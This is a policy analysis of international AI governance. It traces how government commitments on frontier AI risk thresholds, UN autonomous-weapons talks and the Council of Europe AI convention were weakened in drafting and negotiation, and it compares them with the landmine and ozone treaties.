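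The ministers had a clear deadline, the Paris summit, which opened less than nine months later, but the rest of the commitment was vague. "We" meant 27 governments and the EU, and the ministers did not say which of them would write the first draft. They stated a plan and an ambition to produce proposals, but did not name the body that would consider them. They assigned nobody to report whether the proposals were delivered.

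British officials described the promise in stronger terms. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that 27 nations "commit to work together" on severe risks. A minister then told Parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*. By February 2025, the organisers of the panel *Thresholds for Frontier AI* were again calling it an "ambition".

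The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, followed up with a public consultation and an expert survey in autumn 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report that 166 of the 379 experts they invited took part and rated up to 98 statements. Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They disagreed about the role of training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model. It is easy to measure, but developers can game it and it is a poor guide to risk. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and its designers admit that the questions may have implied that they were.

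At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, gives an example of a finished threshold from aviation. US regulators require that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because the systems keep changing and there is little data on past accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

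The account ends with open questions, such as what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and gives an email address for anyone working on them. It says the Paris discussions "started this urgent process", though governments had hoped to have proposals ready before the summit. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had urged the Seoul signatories to use the Paris summit to agree on first steps, beginning with agreement that international thresholds were needed. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds. Six months later, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

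Governments therefore held the consultations they had promised, but the summit where their proposals were due produced only an expert discussion. It is hard to say that any of them broke its word, since each could point to the consultations and say that it had only stated an ambition. The survey shows that technical uncertainty was a real obstacle, but it would not have stopped one named institute from publishing a draft with provisional numbers. Politics probably mattered too, since the United Kingdom, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, and the United States both changed governments before Paris. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic published their own thresholds, as companies had separately pledged to do in Seoul.

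### Why the United States refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi

Reports suggest that the United States refused to sign the Paris statement more because of the subjects it covered than because of any duty it imposed. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that "language around multilateralism" had put the Americans off, in a report reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. The final statement doesn't mention existential risk, but it covers sustainability at length, refers to several UN processes and lists international governance among its priorities.

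The New Delhi declaration has almost none of this language. It does not mention the United Nations or governance, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. It treats AI's energy use as a matter of efficiency and includes a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty".

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though its opposition to global governance had hardened since the Paris summit. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that US officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at the time of the Paris summit. In New Delhi, Kratsios told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

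The United States may also have had a commercial motive. Kratsios spent much of his speech promoting an export programme for American chips and models, and endorsing the host's text was an easy courtesy to a large customer. The United States endorsed it even though China, Russia and Iran did too, a year after Vice President JD Vance had warned governments in Paris against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes".

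The British case is more puzzling. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) complained that the Paris text was vague, lacking "practical clarity on global governance" and avoiding the harder questions about national security. But the Financial Times quoted a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive", and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI suspected that Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington. The UK then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no passage on global governance and does not mention national security. If vagueness had been the real objection in Paris, the UK would have had more reason to object in New Delhi.

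### Whether weaker texts gain more signatures

Underdal's law suggests that a text should attract more parties when it requires less of them. The totals seem to fit, since the fewest states joined the Seoul statement, which had the firmest wording, and the most joined the New Delhi declaration, which had the weakest.

But the totals also reflect who was invited. Bletchley Park was a closed event about AI risks, according to Brookings, while India opened its summit to 300,000 people and sought out countries that had played little part in the earlier summits. Fiji, for example, signed the looser 2026 text but not the stricter 2023 one, probably because it had no chance to sign in 2023.

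A fairer test is to compare states that could have signed several of the texts. China signed at Bletchley Park, attended the Seoul meeting but did not join the ministers' statement, and signed the two later texts, neither of which mentions testing. That fits the theory, but it is only one state, and China may have had other reasons. The United States and the United Kingdom are evidence against the theory. They signed the firmest text and refused a looser one, so removing duties did not keep them signing.

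The United States seems to have objected to the references to multilateral governance even though they carried no duties. Removing duties therefore makes a text easier to sign only if the remaining words do not offend anyone. The New Delhi drafters removed both the duties and most of the language that the United States reportedly disliked.

Vague declarations can also lose support outside government. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries before the Paris signing not to sign because the text was too vague and unambitious. No government is known to have refused to sign because of that advice, although Britain's official explanation for not signing was close to the institute's argument.

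### The case against the New Delhi text, and the reply

Critics of the New Delhi declaration mostly object that it is too generic to matter. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) found "gaping silences" in it and asked whether it would influence the UN's first dialogue on AI governance that July or be merely ceremonial. The magazine Civil Society called the text well crafted but full of "motherhood statements" that anyone could accept, with no way to enforce them.

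Defenders of the summits respond that they should not be judged by their declarations. Brookings writers who took part in the New Delhi meeting called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", but thought its turn towards adoption and development reflected what much of the world wanted. Many governments fear that cost, regulation or systems built for other languages will shut them out of AI. Meeting in India gave them a say in the summits' agenda.

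Safety work also continued on the sidelines of the summit. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, and an OECD panel discussed a second version of the reporting system for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The network of national safety institutes that grew out of the early summits still meets. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI companies voluntarily promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The Seoul ministers had recognised the need for such testing, so a little of what they said about testing survived outside the governments' declaration.

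This is a fairly persuasive defence of the summits but a less persuasive one of the text, because a declaration about access could have been as specific as one about safety. It could have stated how much computing power richer countries would share, who would pay and by when. Instead, the endorsers recognised "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources".

In his speech, Kratsios was more specific about help for poorer countries. He named four US agencies and a World Bank fund that had started AI financing programmes, so governments would know which offices to contact. He also announced a volunteer corps to help countries use AI. He gave no amounts or dates, and the help was tied to buying American technology.

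Regular summits could also make vague promises specific, as later conferences did for the ozone convention. The Seoul ministers tried this when they set the Paris summit as their deadline for proposals on thresholds, but the attempt failed. Each summit has a new host with its own priorities, and no permanent secretariat carries unfinished work from one to the next. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

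## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The AI summits mostly left only finished texts, so outsiders can rarely tell who removed a duty, or when. The United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, are better documented. In the autumn of 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, governments had to agree on wording twice, in September on what rules for these weapons might contain and in November on whether to negotiate such rules at all. Both texts lost some of their firmest words in the last hours of the talks.

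### The convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states accept separately. The Swiss Mission in Geneva lists five, covering undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

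The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. The group consists of government delegations rather than independent experts, and any party can attend. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the delegations' proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures.

In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate" by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open what kind of instrument it would be, according to a United Nations report (2025). "Elements" are possible contents, and an "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments that disagreed about whether they wanted a treaty could work on the same draft.

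The consensus rule also covers procedure, so a single party can hold up an agenda. The convention has not been productive under this rule. In 2025 the parties cut their annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt the protocol on explosive remnants in 2003, but it deals mainly with clearing up after a war.

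### What the September draft lost

From 2024 onwards, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, revised a single "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and its last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

One argument that week was over the draft's statement that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate noted that some states still wanted to know what standard of predictability the text required. Australia and Singapore suggested adding a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, and wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Ukraine's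 delegate thought the requirement was "ordinary common sense", since any responsible commander wants a reliable weapon.

The doubters had a point. "Predictable" sets no measure, and "adequately predictable" lets each army decide how much is enough.

On Thursday, 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft that deleted one paragraph. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He therefore left the subject to possible future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine's delegate had earlier asked whether the paragraph was meant to work like the "never under any circumstances" clauses in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

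Most delegations that spoke on Thursday could accept the new draft. Switzerland's delegate called it a minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium's said delegations could not dilute it any further. The Russian delegate welcomed the draft but wanted more "fine-tuning" and had not had time to study the new passages. The US delegate described the remaining work as "really a technical exercise" of stating legal principles accurately and making clear which passages were not law.

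The next day's changes went well beyond that. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on Friday that the two countries' opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The Washington Post later reconstructed the day from documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the Post's report, American and Russian diplomats removed three things:

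- language requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner
- a provision requiring ethical considerations in the use of such weapons
- a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack

Human Rights Watch, which had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, listed further cuts. The final report no longer mentioned design and development, explainability or traceability. It also referred to international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, where the draft had referred to international law in general.

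The provision on human review was the most specific of the three. It described an act and specified when the act had to happen, so an investigator could later have asked who reviewed a target. The objection that "predictable" has no agreed meaning does not apply to this provision.

UN transcripts support parts of the Post's account. The following week, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" had made at the last minute. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of passages on ethics and on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Both statements are in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither delegate named the countries responsible, and the US and Russian governments did not answer the Post's questions.

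### Ten lawyers and a stopped clock

The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. By then the UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been told to leave the room.

These numbers matter because small edits can have large legal effects. Replacing "international law" with "international humanitarian law" takes human rights law out of the sentence, though it looks like tidying. A team of ten can divide up the paragraphs and work in shifts, but a delegate working alone has to notice the change, work out whether it matters and perhaps consult their government while the next edit is already on the screen.

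A larger Austrian team would probably not have saved the passage on ethics, since either the United States or Russia could have blocked the report with a single lawyer. The size and speed of their delegations more likely affected how many changes they could get through in a day.

The deadline also helped them, because this was the group's last session before it had to report. The delegations that had ruled out further dilution on Thursday had to choose on Friday between a diluted report and none. In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so, and called delegations back for 7.30 that evening, according to the United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, but in den Bosch still dated it to Friday.

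The report they adopted still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the laws of war. It also defines the weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. A weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation chosen by soldiers may fall outside the definition, but one that picks its own targets from a general class falls within it. The US delegate said that such a definition had "long eluded" the group. Turkey joined the consensus only after putting on record that "must" in the text restated existing duties and created no new ones.

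### What the United States and Russia said they wanted

At the preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that law is meant to limit. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons, but thinks each state should decide how. It wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions".

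The American delegate asked for more time in that meeting but did not reject an instrument. The group had not agreed on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, or on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States proposed a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November, according to Jurist, it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. American policy was unsettled, because President Trump had ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June and the new version had not appeared by late September.

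Most other governments replied that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Russian argument also fits poorly with the September deletions. If autonomous weapons spare civilians because they are more accurate than soldiers, their makers should have little trouble meeting a requirement that the weapons be reliable. The specialist subgroups that the United States proposed could have defined "reliable", which would address a military lawyer's possible concern that critics might use an undefined word in an international text to call a lawful weapon unlawful.

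### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The Seventh Review Conference, the parties' main decision-making meeting, opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty proposed two timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish negotiations within a year. An Irish-led plan, described in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), would have given an expert group 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and required a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. More states backed a slower proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

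Halfway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Even so, the proposal had far more support than opposition.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next, describing the wording at each stage.

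| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All operative parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
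| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. Other sources confirm the result but not every step. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Jurist, which cites the conference's draft final document, adds that they postponed the decision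 on its legal form. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the objections he reports from the last hours are all Russian. The evidence on the United States is more general, though Swissinfo, quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also names it among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban.

Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions allowing him to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The alternative bracketed in Thursday's text, "consider and formulate", came from the expert group's old mandate. A delegate might well return to that wording either because he had no instructions or because he had been instructed to change nothing.

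The change of verb may be the less important loss, although it attracted most of the attention. Diplomats also "elaborate" treaties. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. That committee had to write a convention, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons has to produce only "an instrument".

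| | Old mandate, 2024–2026 | Proposal with majority support | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | "Consider and formulate" | "Negotiate" | "Elaborate" |
| Product | "A set of elements of an instrument" | A protocol | "An instrument" |
| Legal force | Left open | Binding | Left open until the drafting ends |
| End date | Review Conference in 2026 | 2028 | 2028 |

The deadline and the expert group's responsibility for the work stayed the same, but the group could now meet the deadline with a non-binding text that prohibits nothing. The group is also supposed to recommend whether the text should become a protocol. Because the parties decide by consensus, the United States or Russia can block that too.

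The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". This is partly right, since the group must now draft an instrument, while the old mandate required only a list of elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the achievement but conceded that it could be viewed either positively or negatively. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

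### Keeping the military powers in the room

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons are worth little without the states that have the most advanced weapons. At the preparatory meeting, India's delegate valued the convention because it brings "major military powers" together with a wider membership, and Korea's delegate warned that separate efforts would undermine one another. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but advised against moving the talks elsewhere. Even the UN and the Red Cross said in August that the November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

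In September, the consensus rule did get the United States and Russia to accept a text stating that lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human control and judgement. Other governments can now quote that text to them.

Governments have twice before gone outside the CCW to write stricter treaties. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They finished the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and the United States pulled out after failing to win exceptions for its own mines. In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in 2008.

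Both treaties do well on the five-part test. Each party to the mine ban must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear them. The treaty on cluster munitions allows eight years for stockpiles and ten for clearance. Parties to both treaties report to the UN every year and can question one another's compliance, and campaigners publish a yearly report on them. This fits the theory of the reluctant state, since the duties became stricter once the most reluctant governments could no longer block them.

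The drawback is that the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to Ukrainian forces. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A strict treaty made outside the CCW can therefore also lose members that border a power that has not joined it.

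Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban this way. Many armies used landmines, so a treaty without the great powers still removed millions of them. The most advanced military AI is concentrated in a few countries, including some that oppose a treaty. Inspectors can count mines, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. But autonomous drones are likely to become cheap, and a treaty would then bind many states that could otherwise buy them.

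States could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, where the military powers can take part but have no veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. States that oppose such a treaty can decline to join, but they cannot stop the others from finishing it.

Softer wording does not reliably keep the military powers' support either. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce nonbinding declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries present did. Both countries still take part in the CCW talks, where the text is also not legally binding but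 either country can block a sentence it dislikes.

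## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI. Its negotiators agreed from the start that it would be a treaty, so they avoided the argument over binding rules at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where most governments wanted them and had to settle for a mandate that does not require any. But the convention lets each government decide how to deal with private companies, which develop and run many AI systems.

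The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members negotiated the AI treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China, India and Russia did not take part. The treaty is a *framework convention*, which sets out general principles and leaves the parties wide freedom in applying them.

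### The clause on companies, draft by draft

The committee that wrote the treaty published several drafts, and its words on companies changed in almost every one.

| Text | Wording on private companies |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The treaty applies "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" |
| July 2023 | The phrase about private actors is gone |
| December 2023, option A | The treaty "shall apply to activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", whoever carries them out |
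| December 2023, option B | Each party "undertakes to take appropriate steps" on private entities |
| December 2023, option C | Each party "undertakes to take steps to address progressively risks and impacts" from private entities |
| March 2024 | Each party applies the treaty to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |
| Final Article 3 | Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from private actors, with the same choice of method |

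The committee's chair wrote the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) with the secretariat as a basis for negotiation, and no government had agreed to it. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, an academic summary, describes the draft as a broad framework that governments might add to later. The draft may also have covered companies less fully than "broad" suggests, since Statewatch, in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted an earlier draft as proposing rules only for AI that the public sector operates.

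The phrase disappeared after governments had gone through the text once. The Council of Europe's July *Consolidated Working Draft* (2023) also dropped specific rights for people affected by AI, such as a right to human review. Company representatives seem to have relaxed. Their attendance at plenary sessions fell considerably after the July draft came out, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025).

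In December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three options for the treaty's scope. Option A treated public bodies and companies alike. Options B and C separated them and used a weaker verb for companies. The word "progressively" in option C would have let a government start small, with no deadline for finishing.

Negotiators settled the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it on 17 May. The final wording, "shall address", requires more than "undertakes to take steps" in options B and C, and the word "progressively" is gone. In the version that the Council of the European Union (2024) reproduced, governments must also act "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the treaty.

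The phrase "other appropriate measures" gives parties freedom in how they carry out the treaty. In the explanatory report it issued with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that parties need not pass new laws and may use voluntary measures. Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that observed the talks, warned in *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) that the phrase could cover anything from non-binding codes to self-regulation.

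Suppose a city's welfare office hires a contractor to screen benefit claims with an AI system. The treaty's principles apply in full, because the contractor acts on behalf of a public authority. If a bank uses the same system to screen loan applicants, its government has to "address" the risks, but could try to do so by encouraging banks to write a code of conduct.

### Opt-in and opt-out

Governments negotiated the wording in a closed drafting group. The United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions private, according to a Euractiv report cited by Statewatch. The drafts therefore show what changed but not which governments wanted the changes, and accounts of their positions come from leaks and interviews. Hoxtell's study, the fullest of these accounts, draws on seven anonymous interviews, only one of them with a representative of the European Commission, which negotiated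 for the EU.

According to Hoxtell, the argument was over whether the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them (*opt-out*) or only if a government chose to include them (*opt-in*). The Commission wanted opt-out, which matched the EU's AI Act. The United States insisted on opt-in, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

American officials said they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them. President Biden could give orders to federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but existing law gave him little power over other companies' use of AI, and Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI. On its own, his administration could not have kept a promise to regulate those companies.

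This explains why the United States wanted an exemption. It still rejected opt-out, which would have given it one, because it would have had to ask for the exemption in public. Hoxtell remarks that the final text spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

He describes the result as a victory for opt-in, which is slightly too simple. Under a pure opt-in model, a government that said nothing would have no obligations. Article 3 requires every party to do something about companies and, in a concession won by the Commission, to declare which method it has chosen.

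The United States had no vote in the committee, since it isn't a member of the Council of Europe. It prevailed anyway because other governments wanted its signature, which made it a "pivotal" party in Underdal's sense.

### Why the EU could afford a flexible text

Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. They accepted a flexible text to make the treaty more global, which is the trade between depth and breadth that bargaining theory describes. The EU gave up little in this trade because its AI Act was going to bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. EU officials knew that obeying the Act would satisfy the treaty, and according to Hoxtell this shaped their whole approach to the talks.

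People in countries without such a law lost more, because they had more to gain from a strict treaty. More generally, campaigners told negotiators that most of the risks came from how private companies design and use AI, and that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full.

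The EU did get signatures in return for its concession, including that of the United States in September 2024, but the concession has not yet brought in any party from outside the EU. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had not ratified by October 2026, and Hoxtell thinks US ratification under President Trump is highly unlikely. Perhaps none of these countries would have signed an opt-out text, in which case the concession did achieve something.

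### National security, with the sides partly reversed

The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, while the EU wanted an exemption. American officials argued that governments that respect human rights should not excuse themselves on security grounds if the treaty was to become a global standard. They also had a strategic reason, since any state may eventually apply to join, and a duty covering security agencies would keep out governments, such as China's, that would not accept limits on those agencies.

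The Commission could not agree because EU governments had given it no mandate to discuss national security, and the United States gave way. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and those governments had just insisted on excluding it from the AI Act.

The December 2023 draft still contained four options for how the convention would treat security activities. Under three of them, a party could exempt or restrict these activities only "if" it conducted them in line with international law, including human rights law. The fourth protected any measures a party "determines are necessary", consistent with its obligations under that law. Three of the four options covered only "essential" security interests.

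The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The "if" made lawful conduct a condition of the exemption, so a government that spied on its citizens illegally would have lost the exemption. The new wording is weaker because the government could argue that the exemption holds even when its agencies break the law. A month before ministers adopted the treaty, PACE proposed making compliance with human rights law an explicit condition, but the ministers did not include one. Campaigners still count the phrase as a partial success, since the treaty could have exempted security agencies without mentioning human rights.

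The EU now applies the exemption strictly. When governments approved the treaty in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), they told the Commission not to discuss national security at meetings of the parties.

In both disputes, the side that could point to a legal limit at home won. The American negotiators lacked authority over companies, and the Commission lacked it over security agencies. Each got an exemption that fitted its law, and every other party can now use both exemptions.

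### The duties that stayed firm

Two procedural duties remained fairly precise after the negotiations. Each party must declare how it will deal with companies and must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives. The table applies the five-part test to both duties and to the duty on companies that they are meant to support.

| Duty | Owner | Act | Measure | Deadline | Checker |
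|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address risks from companies' AI | Each party | Left to the party | None | None | The Conference, using the party's own report |
| Declare a method | Each party | Submit a declaration | One of two options, with no required detail | On signing or ratifying | The Secretary General, who receives it, and anyone who reads the public record |
| Report on what it has done | Each party | Submit a report | Left to the Conference | Within two years of becoming a party, then periodically | The Conference |

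The declaration passes most of the test, but a government can make one without revealing much. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only three declarations on companies so far, because most signatories are waiting to make theirs until they ratify. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU says it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine says it will take "other appropriate measures" but does not identify any. Governments can also change their declarations at any time.

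Switzerland is further along in choosing its measures. Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a planned law covering areas such as transparency, non-discrimination and supervision, alongside industry standards and voluntary commitments. OFCOM, the communications regulator, has already published a guide to help companies and trade associations write their own codes of conduct. Public consultation on the law is due in spring 2027, so the voluntary measures are arriving first, though the government may still put the more important duties into the law.

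The reports could eventually put pressure on governments that do little. But the Conference is made up of the governments it will be checking, and it can make recommendations but not impose penalties. The treaty also requires each party to have an independent domestic oversight body, which may turn out to be stricter.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, most recently Albania, in June. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty was not in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It takes effect about three months after the fifth.

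Under the Council of the EU's decision, only the EU itself will become a party to the convention, not its 27 member states. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members must come from members outside the EU. Fifteen of those members have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The EU, the only party so far, has also promised to do very little that is new. Under the decision, it will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty's depth for the EU is close to zero. The treaty may still make EU governments a little more reluctant to weaken the AI Act, since the EU would have to explain to the other parties how it was meeting its obligations.

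### Would a later protocol tighten it?

Defenders of the treaty reply that a framework is meant to be loose at first. Its drafters wrote in the preamble that "further instruments" might supplement it, and the best precedent is the ozone treaties.

In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, governments agreed to take "appropriate measures" against harmful activities but did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, while the European Community had preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home.

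On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. For industrialised countries, it set these limits relative to their consumption in 1986:

- From July 1989, they could use no more of five CFCs than they had in 1986.
- From July 1993, they had to cut this by 20%.
- From July 1998, they had to cut it by 50%.
- From 1992, they had to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

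Developing countries with low consumption could delay the limits by ten years. Parties had to report their figures every year and restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

The AI convention is not in force, but the ozone case shows that governments can build on a treaty before it takes effect. They adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988. But the Vienna conference had passed a resolution asking the head of the UN Environment Programme to convene talks on CFCs, with a conference to adopt a protocol "if possible in 1987". The AI convention came with no equivalent. Hoxtell reported in 2025 that officials were discussing a standing committee that could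 reopen negotiations, which is a much weaker starting point than a named official and a target year.

A frightening measurement also made it easier for governments to agree on firm limits in Montreal. In May 1985, British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. They suspected CFCs, but scientists had not yet established the cause when governments signed, so firm limits did not require proof. AI has had alarming incidents, but no comparable measurement that governments accept as a reason to act together.

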